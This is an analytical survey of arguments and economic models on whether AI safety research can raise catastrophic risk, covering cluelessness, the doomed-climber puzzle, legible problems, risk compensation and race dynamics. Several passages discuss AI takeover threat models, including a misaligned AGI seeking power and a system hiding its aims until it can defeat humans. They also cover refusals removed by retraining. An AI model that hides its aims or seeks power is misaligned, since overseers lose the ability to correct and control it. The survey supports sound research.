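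DiGiovanni argues against assuming that the possibilities nobody has thought of cancel out, as the old lady's dictators do, because each new discovery is evidence about what remains undiscovered. Suppose someone who campaigns for the welfare of AI systems realises that public sympathy might help a dangerous AI to take over. They now have some reason to expect other drawbacks they haven't noticed. How strong that reason is depends on how people come up with such ideas, and people may mostly notice the ones that interest them or that their friends discuss. A reader objected that if discoveries reveal a bias, people can correct for it. DiGiovanni answered that the discoveries suggest biases in several directions, with no clear way to combine them.

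### Best guesses, planning and doing nothing

In a later summary, also titled *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) reduces the argument to three premises. To prefer one act to another on impartial grounds, people need a reason to expect its total consequences to be better. If their understanding of those consequences is too vague, they have no such reason. At present, their understanding is too vague. If all three premises are true, impartial concern for others gives nobody a reason to choose AI safety work over any other activity.

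The most common objection is that people have to choose something, so they should act on their best guess. DiGiovanni accepts that they have to choose but denies that this gives them an impartial reason to choose one option over another. Defenders of best guesses point to forecasters, who give precise probabilities for political events they know little about and still do better than chance. For example, a forecaster who had done almost no research gave a 10% chance that another EU country would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the euro during 2018, and none did. One success proves little, but the typical forecaster beats chance over many questions. DiGiovanni accepts this as weak evidence that intuition can help with harder problems. But he thinks intuitions about the far future may reflect bias, and that nobody knows how to weigh the forecasters' record against that possibility.

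Another objection is that people who refuse to compare options can make a series of choices that leaves them worse off. Suppose someone considers project B incomparable both to project A and to a slightly improved version of A. If they start with the improved version, they might swap it for B, because they have no preference between the two, and later swap B for the original A, which is worse than what they started with. DiGiovanni replies that this argument depends on the principle that each decision should be treated separately from earlier ones, which he considers much less plausible than his own premises.

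Some safety researchers think that trying must be better than not trying. If two equally skilled teams were about to play an unfamiliar board game, and one spent an hour studying the rules and making plans while the other threw the rules away, most people would bet on the first team, even though its plans might be poor. Similarly, it seems better if somebody has thought about what happens when a programming error makes an AI system pursue the opposite of its goal than if nobody has.

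The analogy works best for planning that stays private. Studying the rules does not help the other team or tempt anyone to raise the stakes, while published safety research can reach every company that is building AI. Defenders answer that a vague worry about side effects shouldn't stop a project with a clear benefit, just as firefighters don't let a house burn because wetting the walls might have unexpected consequences. Defenders think doubt is justified only by an equally specific account of harm, which they say is missing for most technical research, though critics disagree. Both sides can accept that some projects are very likely to do more good than harm, so they have to settle the disagreement case by case.

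Richard Ngo is unsure whether most safety work does good, but he has objected to DiGiovanni's argument, roughly on the grounds that if unawareness makes people clueless about AI safety, it also makes them clueless about eating a sandwich, which could have effects that nobody has imagined. DiGiovanni answers that people understand what food does to them and have eaten many sandwiches safely, so any sensible way of filling in the missing details leads to the same verdict. When an act is judged by its effects over the whole future, however, arbitrary details can reverse the verdict. The difference between the two cases is one of degree, but it may be enough to answer Ngo's objection.

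It also means that the problem could shrink as people learn more. *Unawareness as a computational constraint* compares the situation to chess. A beginner may see that a move wins a pawn without noticing that it is a blunder. When a chess program decides whether to stop searching, it estimates how likely it is to have missed something like this. If people discover fewer and fewer considerations that reverse their conclusions about AI safety, they too could become more confident in a best guess, although chess programs have the advantage that their games end with a clear result. Some people who have followed these debates for a decade say that such discoveries have already become rarer, and that most recent ideas refine older ones. DiGiovanni thinks they underrate how often people were vaguely aware of a danger but gave it too little weight because they did not see exactly how it would come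 about.

The EA Forum is a discussion site for effective altruists, who try to find the best ways to do good. In August 2026 it held *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, which invited responses to DiGiovanni's argument. The accompanying competition attracted 76 essays. According to *Results cluelessness critiques competition*, the three judges saw some promise in the winning entries but did not significantly change their minds, and they withheld a special prize of up to $50,000. Their verdict is weak evidence that the objections fail, because DiGiovanni was one of the judges and another, Andreas Mogensen, had defended a similar form of cluelessness.

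A pragmatic reader might ignore the problem, since an argument that gives no reason to do anything also gives no reason to stop working on AI safety. DiGiovanni replies that people have other reasons to act, such as honesty and compassion, which do not depend on the total consequences. He also thinks it matters which premise people reject. Those who set aside the effects they are clueless about should arguably prioritise causes with nearer-term benefits. Those who trust their best guesses should include even the strangest considerations in them, not just the ones that favour their current work.

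Cluelessness does not favour inaction. A researcher who leaves the field also changes which tests exist, what companies believe and who gets hired, and cannot foresee the total effect any better than one who stays. DiGiovanni says that he does not treat doing nothing as the safe default.

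## Arguments that successful safety work makes outcomes worse

A safety test that misses a danger can do harm by reassuring people. Some critics argue that safety work can also make outcomes worse when it succeeds, because of how companies, governments and users respond.

### The doomed rock climber

In *AI safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) describe a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. If she falls now, she will break a few bones. The chalk will help her reach a height from which a fall could kill her, so it would be irresponsible to give it to her.

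The three philosophers think that AI may be in the same position. Their argument has four premises:

1. A safety failure is certain to happen. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure, because they postpone the failure while AI gets stronger.
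4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

If all four premises are true, people should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, in which anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant must decide which premise to reject. The argument does not apply to every safety measure. Sterilising a surgeon's instruments, for example, does not make them more dangerous later.

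Cappelen and colleagues consider three replies, which they call optimism, mitigation and holism. Optimists think that safety can improve quickly enough to prevent a failure. Making disasters rarer is not enough, because the longer the wait, the more powerful the system that causes the next one. Safety has to improve faster than the danger grows, and Cappelen and colleagues doubt that it will, for three reasons. First, every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, such as regulators, programmers and off switches, which limits its reliability (*bottlenecking*). Second, safety gets harder to improve as it approaches perfection, while causing damage takes no precision (the *perfection barrier*). Third, stronger AI might help people protect themselves, but even if protection kept up with the danger on average, it would sometimes fall behind, and a brief lapse would do more damage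 the more powerful AI had become (*equilibrium fluctuation*).

People who favour mitigation accept that AI will fail but want to limit the damage, as a safety net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues answer that mitigation faces the same three obstacles, and that undoing damage is usually harder than preventing it. Mitigation may also make the date of the failure less predictable, which is harmful if each year of delay adds more damage than the last. Suppose the damage equals the square of the number of years until the failure. A failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage, but an even chance of a failure in year 5 or year 15 does 125 units on average. They concede that some measures could be worth having, just as handles fixed to the rock would help the climber get higher but would also give her something to grab to slow her fall.

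Holists think it is a mistake to look only at the first failure. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and the police can save only the village. If they save it, the first successful attack will kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but they should obviously save it. Cappelen and colleagues agree, if the later attacks will happen whatever the police do, but they doubt that AI disasters are like this. An early disaster might lead people to take precautions against a later one, while AI that seemed safe might attract investment and bring the final disaster sooner. They admit that the overall effect of safety measures in such a case is complicated.

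This admission weakens the argument considerably, because people care about the total harm and not just the harm from the first failure. A climber with broken bones stops climbing, but a company whose AI system causes a disaster may repair the system and carry on. Suppose an early failure would kill 100,000 people and a later one 10 million. If development continues regardless, allowing the early failure raises the total to 10.1 million. Allowing it saves lives on average only if it reduces the chance of the later failure by over one percentage point more than safety work would. The argument can therefore hold even if failure is somewhat uncertain. It depends most on the premise that a later first failure makes the world worse, which is true only if an early failure would make people stop or become much more careful.

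The argument also does not apply to safety measures that keep AI from becoming more powerful, such as a pause in development. Cappelen and colleagues mention a ban on certain kinds of AI research as one policy that might follow from their conclusion.

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that preventing accidents removes warning shots that might persuade the public to support a ban on research into more capable AI. They suggest it might be better to let accidents happen and use them to campaign for a ban. In *Automation and its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred (2025) find this idea intuitively appealing but doubt that it is ethical to make serious accidents more likely for the sake of a ban that might never come. They also doubt that it would work. Companies could dismiss a small accident as a fixable glitch, and a very large one might come too late. There may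 be no warning at all if a dangerous system behaves well until it is strong enough to defeat humans. Campaigners would also lose credibility if they had done nothing to prevent the accident they were campaigning about.

In another published response, *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) addresses whether failure is certain, arguing that the companion paper does not show that extremely powerful AI systems will enter destructive conflict with humanity. In their reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne still argue that AI systems will form goals that conflict with human ones. Even if Svarc is right, terrorists using AI could still kill 10,000 people.

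### Problems that leaders can see and problems they cannot

The computer engineer Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, is also worried about what happens after safety work succeeds. Dai calls a safety problem *legible* if company leaders and government policymakers can recognise it, and *illegible* if it is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. The argument has three steps:

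1. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI system, or let others deploy it, while they can see that it has an unsolved problem.
2. They may well deploy it despite unsolved problems that they cannot see.
3. Solving a legible problem therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones.

Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems does little to prevent extinction and may make it more likely. Dai thinks it would be better to make illegible problems legible, and that this is almost as good as solving them. A research project can also go from helpful to harmful without changing, if leaders come to understand the problem it addresses while other problems remain hidden.

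Suppose a new system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe through a legible problem and a separate 10% chance of causing one through an illegible problem. Researchers then cut the 20% to 4%. If the company developing the system was waiting for that reduction before deploying, it now deploys with a total risk of about 14%. If the legible problem had taken longer to solve, other researchers might have used the time to halve the illegible risk, and the total risk at deployment would have been about 9%. But if the company would have deployed the system anyway, the researchers have cut the total risk from 28% to about 14%.

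The argument therefore depends mainly on whether leaders would delay deployment because of unsolved safety problems. One commenter called this the "halt assumption" and doubted it. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok produced its "MechaHitler" posts, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. Others expected competition to make companies deploy systems even with a known 20% chance of catastrophe. Dai replied that the argument still applies to any problems likely to delay deployment.

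That reply makes the argument harder to refute but also much narrower. Another commenter pointed out that Anthropic would be very unlikely to delay a model because of a poor *model spec*, the document that describes how a model should behave. Improving the spec would therefore make the model safer without bringing its release forward. To apply Dai's argument, a researcher has to know which problems would lead a company to delay a release, and the company's leaders may not know this themselves. The commenter who doubted the halt assumption conceded that it could become true later, for example if leaders' threshold for concern changed.

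Work on legible problems may also help researchers solve illegible ones. Dai attributes a version of this objection to Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF. Researchers who learn to align today's models may gain knowledge and skills they need to align much more capable ones. Dai doubts that current approaches will get researchers that far, and asks whether less legible problems would be safer and more valuable to work on. A commenter added that the best time to work on a problem may be when everyone can see it, because researchers can run experiments on it once it shows up in real models. Many people who work on today's models also expect hidden problems to become obvious as AI improves. If they are right, campaigning to make those problems legible matters less than having solutions ready.

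Another reader distrusted any argument that people should avoid an obvious improvement because others will respond badly to it. Dai answered that the usual case against making AI more capable has the same form, since a more capable system does harm only if somebody deploys it too early or fails to secure it. Anyone who accepts that case needs a reason to treat safety research differently. One possible reason is that safety research directly reduces a danger, whatever its other effects, while capabilities research does not.

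The risk from the illegible problems is also hard to judge. Dai gave no examples in the original post, fearing that readers would dismiss them as unreal, but soon published a list called *Problems I've tried to legibilize*. It includes people's tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good, and the possibility that AI systems will need to be good at philosophy before people can trust them to help with safety research. One commenter suspected that many neglected problems are neglected for good reason, and warned that the argument could draw scarce researchers away from urgent work. Dai can reply that a serious but illegible problem would look unimportant to most people, but the argument provides no way to distinguish such a problem from one that really is unimportant.

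### Safety measures that only careful companies adopt

*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, a post on the EA Forum, gives a different reason for thinking that good research can backfire. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. The post's premises are:

1. Companies with more capable AI improve it faster than companies with less capable AI.
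2. Cautious companies, which have higher safety standards, improve their AI more slowly than reckless ones.
3. Reckless companies are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without strong advocacy and policy work, cautious companies will adopt more of the safety measures that researchers recommend than reckless companies will.

If these assumptions are true, each new safety measure slows down cautious companies and helps reckless ones overtake them. Even a small slowdown compounds over time. If a reckless company doubles some measure of capability every six months and a cautious one doubles it every eight, after two years the reckless company will have improved 16-fold and the cautious one eightfold. The leader may also attract more investment and use its stronger models for its own research, which would widen the gap.

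The post compares three futures. In the first, which its author considers the current situation, research is strong but policy is weak, and reckless companies eventually leave cautious ones far behind. If both are weak, cautious companies run only their own checks and stay close enough to the leaders that luck or a breakthrough could put them ahead. If both are strong, every company has to meet the same standards, and those that evade them pay fines. The author therefore recommends spending more on lobbying, advocacy and policy, preferably without cutting research budgets.

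The author thinks the weakest premise may be that safety standards slow companies down. In its favour, safety tests use computing power, and a model that fails one may need retraining. The post also cites Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense and the company's designation as a supply chain risk, which the author says prevented federal contractors from using its products. This suggests a company can lose business by refusing work on safety grounds, but it is much weaker evidence that adopting methods from outside researchers makes a company fall behind competitors.

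Caution could be a commercial advantage for an AI company. Businesses may prefer a supplier that is less likely to leak their data, investors may fear a scandal, and a reckless company may lose months recovering from a serious failure. One objection is that if investors cared about safety, they would pay for more of it and press for stronger rules. Another is that a dangerous AI system might hide its aims until it was too late to recover, and that the safety problems businesses care about may have little to do with extinction.

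The strength of this argument depends on the safety measure. It is strongest for a test that takes weeks of computing time and prevents no commercial problem, because a reckless company has good reason to skip it. If researchers make the test faster to run, they reduce the handicap for companies that use it. Even reckless companies will adopt a technique that makes a product more useful, as RLHF did, but the technique may then speed up AI development.

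The best future the post describes also depends on strong safety research, because governments can require only tests that somebody has developed. Research that puts cautious companies at a disadvantage today could, in a few years, become the basis of a law that binds every company. Whether this makes up for the earlier harm depends on how soon governments act and how far ahead the reckless companies are by then.

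### Obedient AI in the wrong hands

Even if every company adopted the same safety measures and all the measures worked, AI systems would still do what somebody wanted. *Misalignment or misuse* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do every kind of intellectual work much better than humans.

Both success and failure at aligning an AGI could lead to catastrophe. A misaligned AGI would probably try to take power from humans, because power is useful for achieving almost any goal. An aligned AGI would not seek power for itself, but it would give enormous power to the designers or users whose wishes it followed, and they could use that power to dominate everyone else. Nobody could make an AGI carry out a long plan to set up a dictatorship unless it was at least partly aligned. Reducing the risk of an AI takeover may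 therefore increase the risk of misuse by humans.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung deny that this tradeoff follows from the meaning of "alignment". If an AI system were aligned with the interests of everyone who matters morally, it would not help its users exploit any group. People might also align a system just enough to keep it from taking over, without making it a reliable tool for conquest. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore treat the tradeoff as depending on the techniques researchers actually use.

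In *representation engineering*, researchers alter a model's internal activity to make it, say, more honest. The same method can make a model more deceptive. RLHF and similar methods usually train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. A more helpful and honest model is also more useful to a terrorist who gets past its refusals, and a small amount of further training can remove them. When Anthropic researchers introduced *constitutional AI*, which replaces much of the human feedback in RLHF with feedback from a model, they acknowledged that it would make harmful systems easier to train.

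The evidence about catastrophic misuse is less clear. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite two 2024 studies in which people planned a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Access to the model made no significant difference to how workable the plans were. They also cite 2025 reports by OpenAI and Anthropic as evidence that newer models are more helpful for such tasks. A company's own staff, or a government that coerces them, could also misuse a safe model by retraining it to serve their own ends.

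Perhaps developers could train an AGI to resist misuse, since a system smarter than its users and determined not to harm people might be very hard to exploit. But many safety researchers want AI systems to accept correction, and a system that lets people change its goals can also be given bad ones. Companies also have a commercial reason to avoid models that refuse their customers' requests. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see more promise in AI control, in making models behave reliably when people try to trick them, and especially in good governance. They do not think the tradeoff is reason enough to give up on alignment, which may be worth pursuing even if it always makes misuse more likely.

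Whether a safety technique does good depends partly on how bad each kind of takeover would be. Suppose a technique lowers the chance of an AI takeover by 2 percentage points and raises the chance of a human takeover by 1.5 points. It does good if the two outcomes are equally bad, but harm if a human takeover is more than a third worse. *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that a human takeover could plausibly be worse, because future AI systems will probably live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would. It describes current models as kinder, more honest and more selfless than people, but accepts that more training for economically useful tasks could make future models less nice.

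People and AI systems that seize power are not randomly chosen. One commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* noted that a takeover would itself be evidence of unusually bad values. Possible AI values probably vary much more than human ones, so an AI system that took over might be far worse than the average system. Another commenter recalled that several people had considered the question before and concluded that a human takeover would probably be better than an AI takeover.

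The two risks can also call for opposite policies. In remarks collected in *Quotes*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said that some people worried about extinction would prefer to have only a few AI companies, because a few can coordinate more easily and are easier for governments to regulate. But that would leave very few people in control of a very powerful technology, which Toner said has historically turned out badly. Wiblin added that equally well-informed people put the chance of catastrophically losing control of AI anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2. Someone at the top of that range may accept more concentrated power to reduce that chance, while someone at the bottom will think concentrated power is the greater danger.

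### What the arguments need to know about people

All four arguments depend on predictions about how people will respond to safety work or to its absence, and argument alone cannot establish those predictions. The climber argument holds only if people slow down after an early disaster, and Dai's holds only if leaders hold back systems with problems they can see. The uneven adoption argument holds only if reckless companies ignore measures that cautious ones accept. The misuse argument holds only if people who want to dominate others gain control of obedient AI.

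A critic cannot simply add these arguments together, because some of their predictions conflict. If a company ignores the dangers it can see, solving them will not bring its next release forward, so Dai's argument does not apply to it. If every company waits for visible problems to be solved, no reckless company can overtake the cautious ones by skipping that work. If governments are too weak to impose common standards now, the climber argument depends on there being a reason to expect that a disaster would change this before a worse one happened.

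## Models and experiments on developers who take more risk when AI is safer

Economists call it *risk compensation* when people respond to a safer activity by taking more risk. In 1975 Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had largely cancelled out the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously. Similarly, an AI company might release a more powerful model because it has a better safety method. In *Notes on risk compensation*, the economist Phil Trammell suggests that RLHF may already have had this effect, because it makes models more reliable and so may make companies comfortable releasing more capable ones.

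Later studies disagree about how much people compensate. Trammell cites especially strong evidence of a large effect in NASCAR, an American car racing series, but many studies in other areas, including some follow-ups to Peltzman's, found little or no effect. He thinks some effect must exist, because drivers would obviously take more care if their steering wheels had metal spikes pointing at their chests. *Notes on risk compensation* adds that studies may miss slow changes, because drivers need time to notice that their cars are safer and adjust. Even so, Trammell concludes that compensation is probably only partial in most cases, so safety measures usually do some good.

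### One company and no rivals

Trammell's model shows how compensation could be more than complete. People outside a company do an amount of safety work, S. The company then chooses how capable an AI system to build, C. The system either causes an existential catastrophe or is safe, and the probability that everyone survives is

P = exp(−C/S)

Survival is certain if capability (C) is zero, and becomes less likely as capability rises and more likely as safety work (S) increases. The company's payoff is zero if there is a catastrophe and C + k if everyone survives, where k is how much more the company values life without AI than a catastrophe. The company therefore chooses C to maximise its expected payoff, exp(−C/S) × (C + k).

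As C increases, the payoff from survival rises at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k) and the chance of survival falls at a proportional rate of 1/S. The company stops increasing C when the two rates are equal, at C = S − k, or builds nothing if S is less than k. Substituting this choice into the first formula gives a survival probability of exp(k/S − 1). If k is positive, this probability falls as S rises, so safety work makes a catastrophe more likely. The table shows the results when k is 1.

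| Safety work (S) | Capability the company chooses (C) | Chance of survival | Chance of survival if C cannot exceed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 12 | 11 | 0.40 | 0.78 |

Doubling S from 2 to 4 would raise the chance of survival from 0.61 to 0.78 if the company kept C at 1. Instead the company triples C, and the chance falls to 0.47. The choice is rational for the company, whose expected payoff rises from 1.21 to 1.89, because it values the extra capability more than the safety it gives up. Someone who cares only about survival would prefer that the safety work had not been done.

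Safety work can increase the total number of accidents by making a dangerous technology worth using. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, so there would be fewer crashes. Wei Dai's argument that solving visible problems leads to earlier deployment also depends on safety work leading people to use a system they otherwise wouldn't.

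The result depends on k. If the company considers life without AI as bad as the catastrophe, k is zero and the chance of survival is 0.37 however much safety work people do, because the company turns every improvement into extra capability. If it considers life without AI even worse than the catastrophe, k is negative and safety work raises the chance of survival. Trammell thinks a positive k is the most plausible case.

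The last column of the table shows the results when capability has a limit. Once the company reaches that limit, it cannot use further safety work to build anything stronger, so the work only improves survival. The chance of survival falls from 1.00 to 0.47 and then recovers to 0.78. Trammell thinks this explains why flying became safer. Passengers would gain little from a plane that flew as recklessly as possible, so airlines had little reason to give up the extra safety. A racing driver has much more reason to give it up, because going slightly faster may win the race.

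The result does not depend much on the exact formula. One reader objected that in Trammell's formula any increase in capability adds some risk, although some useful AI poses no threat of catastrophe. Trammell tried a different formula, P = 1 − C²/S, in which the first small increases in capability are almost harmless. With k at zero, the chance of survival is two-thirds regardless of the amount of safety work. With k at 1, it falls from 0.89 to 0.78 as S rises from 1 to 8. In both formulas, safety work makes highly capable systems more attractive to build. Trammell therefore suggests looking for work that mainly protects people from systems that companies would deploy anyway.

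Companies may also misjudge how safe their systems are. A company that believes outsiders have done twice as much safety work as they have will choose C = 2S − k. With S at 2 and k at 1, this overconfidence lowers the chance of survival from 0.61 to 0.22. Raising S to 4 lowers it further, to 0.17, so the effect of more safety work has the same direction as it does without overconfidence. Compensation becomes stronger if the company overestimates how much each new piece of safety work helps.

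If a company has already fixed its plans when new safety research arrives, the research makes those plans safer. In practice companies respond after a delay, and until they do, the research reduces the risk.

Another reader doubted that companies are holding back much because of safety. If they are already building as fast as they can, safety work cannot encourage them to go faster, and its effect is simply good. Trammell guessed that companies were holding back little when he wrote, because even the most advanced systems were neither very capable nor very dangerous. He thought there was a good chance this would change once companies could build systems that offered enormous benefits at a large risk. Reports in late 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic have much stronger models than they have released suggest that this may be changing.

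The same reader argued that much technical safety research also helps people learn how large the risks are. If all developers have a similar picture of the danger, the most optimistic one is less likely to press ahead while the others wait. Trammell agreed that research showing a company that it has underestimated a risk differs from research that makes its systems safer, and that the first kind could reduce the danger even when compensation is strong.

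### Adding competition

Competition gives a company another reason to use safety advances to build more capable systems. Robert Trager and colleagues developed the *safety-performance tradeoff model* to study this, and Modeling Cooperation worked with Trager to make it an interactive web app. In the model, a safety breakthrough lets companies build equally capable systems at lower risk, or more capable systems at the same risk.

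Suppose two companies each plan to release a system with a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and a breakthrough halves the risk of every possible system. If neither changes its plans, each system's risk falls to 5%. But both companies could now build a stronger system, whose risk the breakthrough cut from 20% to 10%, and neither wants to lose to a rival that does. If both build it, each system they release has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, so the breakthrough has not made anyone safer.

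Companies may also be working at a *performance boundary*, where further improvements in performance cost too much. Safety improvements always reduce risk at this boundary. Successive small safety improvements may therefore achieve nothing at first and start to help only once they have brought companies to the boundary. According to Modeling Cooperation, safety improvements may be most useful when companies care little about safety, because such companies are already at the boundary. That is discouraging if these companies are also the least likely to adopt new safety methods.

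Total risk can also rise in the model, but only if the improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins the race. Modeling Cooperation calls these assumptions "quite restrictive" and thinks the result is highly unlikely to apply in practice. Risk rises more easily in Trammell's model, partly because his formula makes safety work help in the same proportion at every level of capability. Using his result to make predictions about AI companies would require evidence that real safety methods work this way.

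*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models how the price of computing power affects safety. In the model, each company buys computing power and divides it between performance, which helps it win the race, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster. Safety can also become harder to achieve as performance rises.

Suppose that quadrupling the computing power used for performance doubles performance, and that quadrupling the computing power used for safety doubles the odds of a safe outcome at a given level of performance. If those odds also fall with the square of performance, a company that quadruples both ends up with half its original odds. If they fall only with the square root of performance, its odds improve by about 40%. Jensen and colleagues find that when companies are identical, making computing power more expensive improves safety only in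 cases like the first, where performance grows faster than the ability to make it safe.

They also consider subsidies for one company's computing power. A large enough subsidy can make a disaster as unlikely as one wants, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured company can concentrate on safety. A smaller one can do harm by leading rivals to put less effort into safety. Subsidising the more cautious company typically helps if it believes safety is much harder to achieve than its rivals do, but often reduces safety if their views differ only a little.

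This counts against the idea that helping the more careful company must make a race safer. However, the model assumes that a company gains nothing from better performance except a higher chance of winning, so a company with an overwhelming lead has no reason to push further. Jensen and colleagues tested their claims by computer for many sets of assumptions but did not prove them in general.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. They find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms increases the risk, because together the firms put more of the pool into speed. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI safer or more dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues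 also find that in markets above this size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

### How much safety research might buy

None of these models estimates how much protection a given amount of safety research provides. The economist Li Gan tried to estimate this with three related models published in November 2026. They cover the period from an AI system that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months, and a company uses half of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and the rest for customers. The chance of a catastrophe is 75%. These main figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, or Gan's own assumptions, so the results describe a scenario rather than predict what will happen.

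A regulator who wants more safety research has to take computing power from customers or from capability research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds that taking it from customers, mostly early on, reduces the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the original chance is lower. Customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the period. Early research is more valuable because the knowledge it produces protects people from every later model. Slowing capability research as well would reduce the chance of a catastrophe by less than one more percentage point for the same loss to customers.

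In this model, the regulator decides how the company uses its computing power, and capabilities arrive on the same dates as before, so the company cannot respond to better safety by building faster. The estimates show what safety research might achieve without risk compensation, if the research is as productive as Gan assumes.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines whether a regulator can promise both to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling of around 1% and to delay AI by no more than 12 months. Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. Even if a company used all its computing power for safety, this would take 17.2 months at the productivity Gan assumes. The regulator has 30 months, so it might be able to keep both promises. But Gan says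 that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of a catastrophe. If it were only half as productive as assumed, the halvings would take more than 34 months and the regulator would have to break one of its promises.

If productivity is high enough, the company can spend the first months entirely on safety and then develop AI at the usual pace. Computing power grows so quickly that a company starting a year late needs only one-eighth of its computing power for capability research, instead of half, and can use some of the rest for safety. At the lowest productivity that allows a version of this plan to work, the chance of a catastrophe is 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services.

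Safety research looks less effective when companies compete. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing for a commercial prize. Each gains from arriving early but counts only part of the danger it creates for the others. They finish in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common speed rule that served their joint interests. Requiring every company to use 25% of its computing power for safety, five times the original share, lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%, while the speed rule lowers it to 4.1%. If the scenario is roughly right, agreeing to slow down would reduce the risk far more than a large increase in safety research.

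Commercial incentives may work better for everyday failures. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives customers bad legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers, which gives it a reason to pay for extra safety training. Competition generally leads these businesses to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The supplier may spend too little, because it receives only part of the benefit of making the model safer.

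A minimum safety standard increases spending in Tsoy's model, although a strict one reduces profits and might drive the supplier out of the market. In an earlier model by another group, weak regulation reduced safety. Tsoy says the results differ because the earlier model represents the costs of safety differently and does not model competition and bargaining directly. Two reasonable models of the same market can therefore lead to different conclusions about whether a rule backfires. Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophes, so its conclusions do not extend to them.

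### An experiment with an imaginary race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online, who played such a race in pairs as rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and also paid more. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. When the game ended, the player who had gone further won a prize worth £2.

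A winner who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback depended on how often the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% in different versions of the game. Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum was 10%, and 56% of the time in each of the other two versions. Fernández Domingos and Han found no support for their predictions that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60% and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices.

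Lowering the maximum made Unsafe development less dangerous, so the experiment offers a rough test of risk compensation, though it was not designed to study it. A winner who chose Unsafe at the average rate would have faced a setback risk of about 51% in the most dangerous version, 33% in the middle one and 6% in the safest. People may have chosen Unsafe slightly more often in the safest version, but this offset very little of the extra safety. Even that small increase is doubtful, because more than two-thirds of the players in the safest version were South African, compared with fewer than a quarter in the middle one, and the difference in behaviour was not significant once the researchers accounted for nationality and other characteristics.

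Players responded more clearly to their rivals. In one analysis, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. Players who had fallen behind also seemed to choose Unsafe more often, although this depended on the statistical model and on their choice in the previous round. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so other researchers need to confirm them.

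The players competed for small sums, and a setback hurt only the winner. An AI company would bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe, so it might be more willing to take risks than the players were. Every version of the game also included a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much less risk people would have taken without one.

### Developers with a fixed budget for safety

Some safety researchers think developers will sacrifice a limited amount for safety, rather than aim for a particular level of risk. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* considers a developer that will give up a limited amount of usefulness to make its AI safer. The developer may share the researchers' concerns but have a dangerous competitor close behind, or it may care less than they do and make limited concessions to keep valuable employees from leaving.

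Suppose a developer will accept a 10% slowdown for safety, and the best measures available within that limit reduce the chance of a catastrophe from 20% to 15%. Researchers then invent measures that reduce it to 8% for the same slowdown. If the developer still accepts the full 10% slowdown, it adopts them and the risk falls to 8%. A developer that was content with a 15% risk would also adopt the new measures, but would use just enough of them to stay at 15% so that it could go faster. Trammell's company does this when k is zero.

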